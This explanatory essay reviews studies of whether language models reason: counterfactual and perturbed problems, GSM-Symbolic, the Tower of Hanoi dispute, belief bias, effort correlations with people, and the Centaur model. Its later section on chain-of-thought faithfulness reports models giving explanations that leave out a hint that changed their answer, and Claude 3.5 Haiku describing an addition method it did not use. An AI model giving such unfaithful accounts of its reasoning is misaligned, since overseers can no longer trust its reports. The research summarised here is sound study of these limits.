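The ARC-AGI tests give AI systems tasks that are new to them. Another kind of experiment starts with a task that a model already does well, then changes something that shouldn't matter to anyone who understands the task. The model's accuracy should barely change if it has learned a general method, but fall if it depends on having seen many similar problems. Two Apple studies of this kind, from 2024 and 2025, became standard evidence for the view that language models don't really reason. Both have since drawn serious criticism, and the models they tested are now old.

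### One problem, altered three ways

Here is a made-up school problem: "Ravi picks 14 plums on Monday and 27 on Tuesday. How many plums does he pick?"

| Alteration | What changes | Correct answer | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 41 | |
| New numbers | He picks 36 and 48 | 84 | 41, from memory |
| Irrelevant sentence | "Five of Tuesday's plums are rather small" | 41 | 36 |
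| Unusual rule | All numbers, including the answer, are in base 9 | 42 | 41 |

In base 9, the left-hand digit counts nines instead of tens. So "14" means thirteen plums and "27" means twenty-five. The total, thirty-eight, is four nines and two ones, written "42".

A model that has only memorised the answer will fail when the numbers change. One that uses every number in a problem in its calculation will subtract the small plums, even though their size is irrelevant, and one that has learned habits for base 10 instead of a method of addition will give the base-10 answer, 41, to a base-9 problem. But each alteration can also cause errors for more ordinary reasons. Larger numbers make arithmetic slips more likely, a reader may reasonably assume the small plums were mentioned for a reason, and people find base 9 hard too.

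### Unusual rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 tasks and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's PaLM-2. The models had to add two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, and judge chess openings in which the knights and bishops had swapped places. They also had to work with "ThonPy", an invented programming language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0.

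A model might fail such a task because it hasn't understood the new rule, so the researchers added a simpler question to check. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one. GPT-4 usually passed these checks.

The models still did consistently and substantially worse under the unusual rules. On addition problems, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use and write about, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closest to base 10. Their accuracy therefore depended partly on how common a rule was in text. Showing GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap on addition problems but did not close it.

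On most tasks, though, the models did better than chance under the new rules, and those that were good at the normal version tended to be better at the altered one. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. They did not test people, but suspected that people could adapt to such rules given enough time. They also admitted that some alterations may have made the tasks harder. Sums in base 9, for example, have slightly more digits on average.

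### The dispute over letter strings

The psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu did include people in their study, *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). One of their tasks used letter puzzles. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", for example, then "i j k l" becomes "i j k m", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. GPT-3 did better overall than 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles.

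Damian Hodel and Jevin West suspected that GPT-3 had learned from similar puzzles in its training data. For their *Response* (2023), they invented an alphabet that begins "x y l k w b", in which "x y l k" should become "x y l w". They also lengthened some of the steps between letters. They tested the new puzzles on people to confirm that the puzzles were fair. Both GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on these versions.

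Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the difficulty might come from counting rather than analogy. To move two places along a shuffled alphabet, a model has to keep track of each letter's position. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to count, it performed at a roughly human level. Without code it did significantly worse, consistent with the earlier findings of Hodel and West and of Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell.

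Whether the code was a fair aid depends on what the test is for. If the test is only for analogy, the code is fair because it just helps with counting, as running a finger along a printed alphabet helps a person. But a system that needs a program to count two letters along has a weakness, even if the weakness isn't in analogy.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell also collected many more human answers. As a control, they asked the models which letter comes next in each invented alphabet, to distinguish a failure to count through the alphabet from a failure to see the analogy. People solved 75% of the simplest puzzles across all the alphabets. They solved only 36% when the puzzle required one further change between the example and the question, and 26% when it required three. Assuming that people find these puzzles easy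 would therefore hold the models to a higher standard than people meet.

### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, took 100 word problems from GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. Filling in the blanks 50 times gave them 5,000 new problems that needed the same steps as the originals. Another version added a sentence that sounded relevant but made no difference to the answer. They tested 25 models, including these five:

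| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models can't do genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

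The drops from new names and numbers are weak evidence for that. Phi-3.5-mini, another of the 25 models, fell from 88.0% to 82.1%, but the first figure comes from only 100 problems. For a model whose true accuracy is 88%, chance typically shifts a score on 100 problems by about three points and can easily shift it by six. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Desi Ivanova and colleagues compared each model's two scores and found that only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new problems, while one did significantly better. Across all the models together, they found only weak evidence of a general decline.

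They also noticed that the new problems could be harder. One original problem involved 62 toys, but its template allowed only totals between 100 and 500. They estimated that errors in adding and subtracting this template's larger numbers would alone lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by 4.5 points.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked this by retesting 20 of the models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty. They found a significant change in eight. The numbers in the new problems did tend to be larger, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. The remaining failures varied. One small model, phi-2, had trouble only with the arithmetic, and its drop disappeared when it could write code for a computer to run. Only two models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their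 training.

Writing code doesn't always help a model solve altered problems. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), a method that had the model write a program was the least robust of those compared on GSM-Symbolic. If a model translates a problem into the wrong program, running that program correctly won't fix the mistake.

Mirzadeh and colleagues added a discussion of significance to their paper. They defend their own test but accept that the declines would not be significant under Ivanova's assumptions.

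### Whether the extra sentence was irrelevant

Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse when problems included the irrelevant sentences, so the effect is not a statistical artifact. The remaining question is whether the sentences were really irrelevant.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun of Apple's experiment with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant sentences, so the rerun used new sentences generated by Opus 4.6. At first, the models' accuracy dropped much as it had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked 945 of the added sentences and classified only 117 as irrelevant. In one rejected sentence, officials reviewed three of a player's baskets and confirmed that they were worth two points instead of three, which could change his total. On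 the 117 remaining problems, accuracy fell by zero to two percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

GPT-4o's result is the most interesting because the rerun used the version that was current when Apple published its study. If GPT-4o could ignore clearly irrelevant sentences, much of its drop in 2024 may have come from taking ambiguous ones seriously. A pupil who reads that five kiwis were small might also think she should leave them out.

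But the rerun also has a weakness. If language models share a tendency to treat irrelevant facts as relevant, a model that checks the sentences will reject exactly those that mislead other models, and the drop will disappear even if the sentences weren't ambiguous. A second check by Opus kept 36% of the sentences, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and the two models often disagreed, but the drop disappeared with either check. Asking people to solve the rejected problems would be a better check. If people also used the extra facts, the problems were ambiguous.

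At least one of the original failures was a plain mistake. The task was to calculate what Liam should pay now for his school supplies, with the added detail that prices had been 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview calculated the total at last year's prices and answered $261.90.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, several of the same Apple researchers published a study of reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, kept the rules of a puzzle the same and changed only its size. They had become suspicious of mathematics tests, partly because models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, the American competition, than on the 2024 edition, while people did better. This suggested that the models had seen some of the older problems in training. With puzzles, the researchers could control the difficulty exactly and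 have a program check every move. They used four:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of *n* disks from the first of three pegs to the last, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers along a line with one empty space, by sliding and jumping forwards. This takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
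- **River Crossing:** get *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

The reasoning models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. For Claude and DeepSeek, the researchers also tested counterparts that answer without a long chain of thought. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

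On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote much less. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, both kinds scored zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks (31 moves), but its accuracy collapsed at about eight disks (255 moves).

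The models also wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew. Near the point of collapse, however, they unexpectedly began to write less, although most were well below their length limits. The effect was strongest in o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues read this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how far extra reasoning can help.

In a further experiment, the prompt included a complete procedure for solving the puzzle, so the model only had to follow it. On both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before.

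"The Illusion of Thinking" also found that the number of moves a puzzle required didn't alone determine its difficulty. Claude could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, but usually made a mistake by about the fourth move of River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The paper suggests that larger River Crossing puzzles are probably rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them.

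### The replies to Apple

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply, appeared within days. Alex Lawsen wrote it with the model Claude Opus, which he credits with most of the text. It makes three main objections.

**Some puzzles had no solution.** The boat in Apple's larger River Crossing puzzles held three people. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the rule that a boat for *k* people is enough only if *k* is at least 4 or there are at most 2*k* − 1 pairs. Three seats are therefore too few for six or more pairs, yet Apple had marked the models wrong for failing those puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues dropped them, but pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable. Accuracy therefore still collapsed without the unsolvable puzzles.

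Answer length can explain only some of the models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens, so 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens, more than the limit of 64,000. But eight disks need only about 2,550, so the limit can't explain a collapse there. Lawsen accepts this and argues that the models chose to stop early. In one output, the stated reason for stopping was "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some of the shorter answers, but Apple's records show that models typically made an illegal move 40 or 50 moves into the eight-disk puzzle, which a decision to stop wouldn't cause.

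The drop was too steep to come only from small errors compounding over a longer answer. Suppose that "almost every time" means 97% with five disks. If the chance of a mistake were the same on every move, the model would still solve the eight-disk puzzle about 78% of the time. It did much worse, so mistakes must have become more likely in the larger puzzle. Apple also ran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness in its choice of tokens switched off, and the collapse remained.

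When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials to estimate a reliable success rate. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one doesn't show that a model can reason through the steps. They compare it to a student wanting to use software in an exam that tests integration by hand.

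Both sides have a point, because the models of early 2025 knew the procedures but could not reliably carry out long ones. For many practical purposes, the program is the better answer. But the failure to follow a procedure given in the prompt was a real weakness, and none of Lawsen's objections changes that.

Apple's study reports no results from people on these puzzles. Many people would lose their place writing out 255 moves without seeing the pegs, and some would stop trying. The people who tested the ARC-AGI-3 games typically gave up on a failed attempt long before their time ran out. A drop in effort on a hard puzzle therefore doesn't clearly distinguish models from people.

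The study also can't show where GPT-6 Astra would collapse, if at all. With its reasoning preserved, Astra planned long series of moves almost perfectly in ARC-AGI-3, so we can't assume it still fails with eight disks.

### Altered problems in 2026

Newer studies suggest that the best models now handle many, but not all, of these alterations. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (April 2026) applies 13 alterations to AIME problems. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the models did fairly well when only the meaning of words changed. Open models such as Qwen3 did much worse on distorted text and problems laid out as visual patterns, where their accuracy sometimes fell to zero.

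Claude Opus 4.6 was an odd exception among the leading models, with an average drop of 52%, but it had almost no trouble with clearly irrelevant sentences in school arithmetic. How well a model handles one alteration is evidently a poor guide to how well it will handle another.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (August 2026) alters the 100 problems that GSM-Symbolic was built from in seven ways, each at several strengths. Changes in format and wording had little effect on the stronger models. But models still did badly on problems they should have declined to answer, above all those with an impossible premise. For example, if Ravi picks 14 plums and eats 20 of them, the right response is to point out the mistake. Reinforcement learning on problems that all have answers may encourage this failure, since it never rewards a model for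 responding that a problem has no answer.

The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (July 2026) gives examples of leading models losing accuracy on altered olympiad-style problems. These examples were selected, so they show that such failures still occur but not how common they are.

### What a drop can show

A drop in a model's score is evidence that it relies on familiar patterns only if the altered problems are no harder or more ambiguous than the originals, and there are enough of them for luck to average out. The best way to check difficulty and ambiguity is to test people on the same problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they wouldn't expect the scores of a pupil with real understanding to vary so much when only the names in a problem change. They may be right, but they report no results from pupils.

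Suppose a model's score falls from 95% to 75% when a set of problems is altered. If people score 90% on both sets, the alteration has exposed a weakness in the model, but if they fall from 90% to 72%, nearly all of the model's drop is explained by the altered problems being harder. The people need enough time, paper to write on and a reason to try, since their scores might otherwise fall only because they are bored.

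When a model's score drops on altered problems and people's scores don't, the model's skill is narrower than its original score suggested. Critics often claim more than that, but the drop doesn't show that the model can't reason, because the cause could be poor arithmetic, as it was for phi-2, or trouble reading an odd format. The cause may matter less than the drop itself to someone who wants to use the model, since real emails and reports are full of irrelevant details.

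Stable accuracy on altered problems is just as easy to overrate as a drop. Apple published the GSM-Symbolic templates, so developers can train models on altered problems, just as they can on ARC-style puzzles. A very weak model may also show little change because it has little accuracy to lose. If a strong model remains accurate on alterations it was not trained on, that is good evidence of a general method for that kind of problem, but not of general ability.

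Performing equally well on familiar and altered problems would also not show that a model reasons as people do. A system that could add as easily in base 9 as in base 10 would have a more general method of addition than most people, which would make it less like them.

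## Whether models reason the way people do

"Human-like reasoning" can mean three different things, and a simple sum shows how they differ.

| Meaning | In the sum 36 + 59 | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same answers | A model and a schoolchild both answer 95 | Scores on the same problems |
| Same errors and effort | Both make more mistakes, and take longer, when a sum requires carrying | Mistakes and time (or length of working) on each problem |
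| Same inner process | Both add 6 and 9, write 5 and carry 1 | Experiments that trace or change the steps themselves |

Making the same mistakes as people is stronger evidence that a model reasons like them than getting the same answers right, because a sum has one right answer and many wrong ones. But the same problems can be hard for different processes, just as a steep hill slows both a cyclist and a diesel lorry.

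Most definitions of AGI require none of the three. *Levels of AGI* ranks systems by performance, OpenAI's charter defines AGI by paid work, and Chollet measures how efficiently systems learn. A system that never made the mistakes people make would score no lower under any of these definitions. Whether models reason the way people do still matters, because people predict each other's mistakes by assuming that other minds work like their own, and they need to know whether they can predict a model's mistakes the same way.

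### Belief and logic

Many people accept invalid arguments because they believe the conclusion, a mistake that psychologists call belief bias. An example is the argument that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, since the same reasoning would prove that cows are flowers. In a 1983 experiment, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

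Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, looked for the same bias in models such as GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. They wrote new problems to avoid contamination and gave them to both people and models. Both did well on very easy inferences, whatever the subject. On arguments like the one about roses, people and all the models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed. The specific arguments that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models, even after the researchers controlled for how believable the conclusions were.

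They also used a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule. The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but most people choose D and 3. People do better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, although the logic is identical.

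In this study everyone had to pick exactly two cards, so a guess had a one in six chance of being right. People overall did not do significantly better than chance. The published version, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), reports that realistic rules clearly helped three of the five models and probably helped the other two. Two of the larger models also beat chance on the arbitrary rules, but even the slower, more careful people did not.

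So the models of that period shared a well-known human weakness, but the study can't explain why. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) lists several later experiments with similar results and notes that the mechanism behind them was still poorly understood.

The resemblance to human reasoning faded as models improved. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023) tested models on 150 trick questions. For example, if a colony doubles in size every day and reaches its full size in 60 days, how many days does it take to reach half that size? The tempting answer is 30, but the correct answer is 59. The earliest models mostly gave nonsensical answers. Later ones fell for the trick as people do, but ChatGPT did not.

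*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 arguments. Belief bias was measured as a model's accuracy when logic and belief agree minus its accuracy when they conflict. The average bias was 10.8 percentage points. The best models had a bias of less than 2 points, and the worst had a bias of 46.9 points.

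The high figures may not show belief bias. Half of the arguments used made-up words such as "blargs", and the researchers counted the conclusions of these arguments as unbelievable. Based on their totals, a model that called every argument invalid would get 78% right when logic and belief "agree" and 26% when they "conflict". That would count as a bias of 52 points, even though the model's answers didn't depend on whether the conclusions were believable. The low figures are more reliable, because a model can't get nearly everything right by giving the same answer every time.

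The gap on Wason's puzzle is now very wide. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (2026) reports these results for a modified version:

| | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude | 98.3% | 94.8% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 84.9% | 87.9% | 45.3% |
| People | 19.0% | 29.3% | 49.1% |

Wason's puzzle is famous, so the models may have learned the answer from text about it. ChatGPT did worse in Russian, which fits that suspicion, since a grasp of the logic shouldn't depend on the language. But whether the models reasoned or remembered, they no longer make the mistake most people make. A system that reasoned like most people would fail this puzzle, so a critic can't fairly complain both that models fail at logic and that they don't reason like people.

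### Response times and reasoning length

On harder problems, people take longer and reasoning models write longer chains of thought. In 2025, Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT tested whether the same problems require more thinking from both. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they gave people and reasoning models seven kinds of problem, from arithmetic to ARC puzzles. They timed the people to the millisecond but counted the models' tokens instead of timing them, because a model's speed depends mostly on its hardware.

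Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that, within one kind of problem, the number of tokens DeepSeek-R1 used and the time people took had an average correlation of 0.57. Across the seven kinds, the correlation was 0.97. The human samples varied widely in size, with 24 people for one set of logic problems and 310 for another.

The correlation of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from only seven points and almost any measure of difficulty would put simple sums at one end and ARC puzzles at the other. The correlation of 0.57 is more informative. Its square is 0.32, so the length of the model's reasoning accounts for roughly a third of the variation in people's times on a typical task.

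Question length could produce some of this correlation by itself, because people need more time to read longer questions. Arthur (2026) removed that effect statistically in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. He gave 120 people and seven reasoning models short stories with the middle missing. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later the performers have to pretend that something was part of the act. The two options for the middle were that he jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance, and the second was correct. Each person answered 40 of the 160 questions.

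After controlling for question length, the correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. The best model accounted for 30% of the variation in people's times, or about 35% of what any model could have explained given the noise in the measurements. But DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, had a correlation of 0.20, and Arthur couldn't reliably distinguish that from the 0.33 of its reasoning counterpart, R1. Reasoning training may therefore explain less of the match than the headline suggests.

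People and models also tended to get the same questions wrong. People correctly answered 82.5% of the questions that R1 got right, but only 47.8% of those it got wrong. Arthur takes this as a sign that the models were reasoning rather than remembering answers. But 47.8% is about what people would score by guessing between two options, so some of these questions may have no clear answer. In the question about Alec, for example, he could have jumped up in front of everyone.

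### What the correlation leaves out

In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) objected that a model might write more on hard problems only because its training examples were longer for hard problems. They varied the length of the reasoning that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b produced, and in one condition removed it. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six tasks. They argued that if the reasoning tokens represented necessary thinking, removing them should have lowered accuracy more.

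This is a good objection to treating every token as a unit of thought, but a weaker one to the correlation itself, because some of the tasks were too easy. A person who checks a simple sum twice also spends time without becoming more accurate, and the time still depends on how long the sum is.

Vankov and colleagues also found, in a sample of 12 problems, that the model wrote about as much for one-digit sums as for two-digit ones. But Hu and Wang, using a larger set of 168 problems, found that harder arithmetic almost always got more tokens. They compared easier and harder problems, such as those with and without carrying, for two models at three effort settings, and the harder problems got more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. People were significantly slower when a sum in digits required carrying, but not when the sum was in words, and gpt-oss-120b showed much the same pattern. A model that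 simply wrote more when a problem looked hard would be unlikely to reproduce this difference between digits and words.

Hu and Wang's main finding is that the correlation with people stays the same at low, medium and high effort. This finding is weaker than it seems because the effort setting hardly changed how much the models wrote on arithmetic. They think the setting acts as an upper limit, and that training has already fixed how a model divides its tokens between problems.

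How a model is trained seems to matter. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained to imitate its written reasoning. R1's average correlation with the time people took was 0.64, while the imitators' was 0.34. The imitators had learned to produce similar text, but not when a problem needs more of it.

These correlations all compare one problem with another. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Han-yu Wang (2026) reanalysed the MIT team's data to compare successes and failures on the same problem, and found a difference the correlations had hidden. On ARC puzzles, people took about 27% longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, while models produced longer chains of thought when they failed.

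The records of people's moves suggest a reason. Among their failed attempts, the quickest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79. Some people evidently gave up early, while others worked hard and still failed. The models' failed attempts contained more phrases such as "wait" and "actually" than successful ones of similar length, as if the models kept returning to the same ideas.

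One weakness of the comparison is that each model tried each puzzle only once, so Wang had to compare different models on the same puzzle, not one model's good and bad attempts. The results were in the same direction for intuitive reasoning but unclear for a third task, on which each model made only five to eight errors. Apple's tower puzzles further complicate the comparison, because models wrote less as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed. The safest conclusion is that models and people find many of the same problems hard but often react differently when they get stuck.

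The MIT researchers don't claim that models recreate human intelligence. In replies to critics, they defended the correlation as a fact about which problems take more effort, and left open how models or people solve them.

### A model fitted to human choices

Researchers can train a model to match people more closely than ordinary models do. Binz, Akata and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. In some of these experiments, people chose between slot machines or tried to remember letters. They then trained the model, which they called Centaur, to predict each choice by adding new weights equal to 0.15% of the total and leaving the original weights unchanged.

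Centaur was trained on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested on the rest. It was scored with the usual penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the person's choice.

| Model | Average penalty | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Psychologists' models, one for each kind of task | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama before the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

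Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. It still predicted people better than the psychologists' model when a familiar task about spaceships became one about magic carpets. When it played a slot-machine game by itself, it earned about as many points as people and explored the unfamiliar machine about as often.

The hardest test used logic questions from the American law school entrance exam, a kind of task the researchers had kept out of the training data. Centaur's penalty was 1.65, better than Llama's 1.92, but a penalty of 1.65 corresponds to a probability of only 19%. The exam offers five answers to each question, so if the experiment kept all five, guessing would have done slightly better than Centaur.

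*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the more basic criticism that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people remember, learn or decide. The paper points out that the same method would work on almost any data with regular patterns, including data unrelated to minds. For example, someone with a long enough record of tides could predict the next one accurately without knowing about the Moon's gravity.

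The criticism is persuasive because Centaur can match people on average but behave completely differently from them under new conditions. Vankov and colleagues cite an experiment in which Centaur repeated 256 digits perfectly. People usually manage about seven, but a model can repeat the whole list because it is all in the input. Accurate predictions of people's slot-machine choices would not have revealed this difference.

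Binz and colleagues hope that psychologists will use Centaur, which they do not present as a finished theory, to find patterns that their own theories miss. A good predictor can help with this even if it works nothing like a brain. But Centaur is not relevant evidence about AGI. It resembles people because researchers trained it on people's choices, which doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra or any other general model resembles them.

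### Judging news sources

Reasoning also includes judgements that no program can check. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), which Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite against Chen and colleagues, is one of the few studies to compare how people and models make such judgements. The researchers asked six models to rate 2,286 news sites as reliable or unreliable from their homepages, then compared the ratings with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites by fixed criteria.

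The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable ones, and two models rated about a third of them unreliable. This mistake was especially common with right-leaning sites. Access to the page made surprisingly little difference. Google's Gemini scored 0.86 out of 1 on a combined measure of accuracy when it was given the homepage and 0.78 when it was given only the web address, which suggests that much of its rating must have come from existing associations with the name.

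Loru and colleagues then had 50 people and a set of Gemini agents follow the same procedure. Each chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at a news site's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. Only 27 Italian news sites were usable for both groups.

The people did not agree with NewsGuard, giving about the same ratings to the sites it rated reliable and those it rated unreliable. Of the sites that people considered reliable, the agents called 77% unreliable. So the models agreed with professional raters, not with the public. Critics who say that models reach human judgements by other means overlook this distinction.

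The agents and the people both ranked factual accuracy first. The agents ranked disclosure of a site's ownership next, while people often ranked it last. People gave more weight than the agents did to emotional language and good writing. Loru and colleagues conclude that models replace deliberate reasoning with statistical associations, and call the resulting illusion of knowledge "epistemia".

The results from web addresses support part of that, but the ranking of criteria doesn't. Professional fact-checkers also look for disclosure of ownership, so on this point the agents resembled experts and the volunteers resembled amateurs. That difference doesn't show that the agents were using statistics and the volunteers were thinking. A ranking also shows only which criteria someone endorses. The agents ranked theirs before reading any articles, and both groups may have departed from their rankings.

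### Whether a chain of thought is faithful

A chain of thought looks like a direct record of how a model reasons. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. One common test works like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question. Suppose it answers B.
2. Ask again, with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. If the model now answers C, the hint probably changed its answer. (Repeating both versions helps to rule out chance.)
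4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) measured how often models mention a hint that changed their answer. Averaged across several kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In most cases, the models wrote what looked like an ordinary argument for an answer they would not have given without the hint.

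A model's faithfulness score depends heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The model may mention a harmful hint because it has to argue against it, whereas a helpful hint agrees with everything else it has written. Whatever the reason, a single percentage can't describe how faithful a model is. *Lie to Me* also reports that reasoning models did much better than ordinary ones in an earlier comparison, but that comparison used only hints that encouraged the models to agree with the user.

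Other researchers cut the written reasoning short, insert a mistake or reword it, then see whether the answer changes. If it never does, the answer didn't depend on the written steps. Arthur mentions a 2024 result in which models did better on some tasks after producing meaningless filler tokens, evidently because the extra computation helped.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) is about another gap, between a model's private reasoning and the answer it shows users. For example, a chain of thought could mention the professor's opinion while the final explanation leaves it out.

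METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that chains of thought can be highly informative even when they fail tests of this kind. A model can copy a letter from a hint without writing out any reasoning, but it is much less able to leave out the steps of a calculation that is too long to do in one pass through the network. The hint test is therefore a poor guide to how much of a long proof is genuine, though it does give good reason not to trust a short justification.

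### Inside a sum

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model answering without a chain of thought, as it added 36 and 59. The researchers looked for patterns of activity that responded to recognisable things, such as numbers ending in 9, and worked out which patterns influenced which others. They then suppressed some of these patterns to check that the answer changed as expected.

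The researchers found two calculations running side by side. One estimated the total, while the other worked out only the last digit, from the fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

The model explained a correct way to do the sum, but it had used a different method. It had presumably learned to explain addition from the many descriptions of the school method in its training text, and learned to add from a different kind of training.

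This case also limits what the response-time studies can show, because a model can evidently add without carrying. When gpt-oss-120b writes more for sums that require carrying, it may be carrying in its written working, which Haiku didn't have. But only evidence about the process, not the length of its output, can show which method it used.

People don't all add the same way, so there is no single human method to compare the model with. Many adults would turn 36 + 59 into 36 + 60 and subtract 1, and some would estimate first. Tracing one sum in a small model from 2024 also reveals little about how the best models of late 2026 do mathematics, let alone how they plan or judge.

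### People's explanations of themselves

People give false accounts of their own reasoning too. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

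This is very close to the hint test, because in both cases something irrelevant changed the choice and the explanation left it out. So an unfaithful explanation can't show that a model isn't reasoning unless it also shows that the shoppers weren't. An unfaithful explanation doesn't make the model human-like either. Haiku's explanation of how it did the sum sounds like a person's because Haiku learned from people's explanations, and it would sound the same whatever happened inside the network.

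The comparison isn't exact, because the shoppers explained their choice afterwards, whereas a reasoning model writes its chain of thought before it answers and can use it along the way. A closer comparison is the working a student writes during an exam. Students sometimes copy an answer from a neighbour and invent the steps, but a long calculation on paper usually did produce the result. A model's notes can also help it solve a problem without reading like a person's, as Astra's private shorthand did in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

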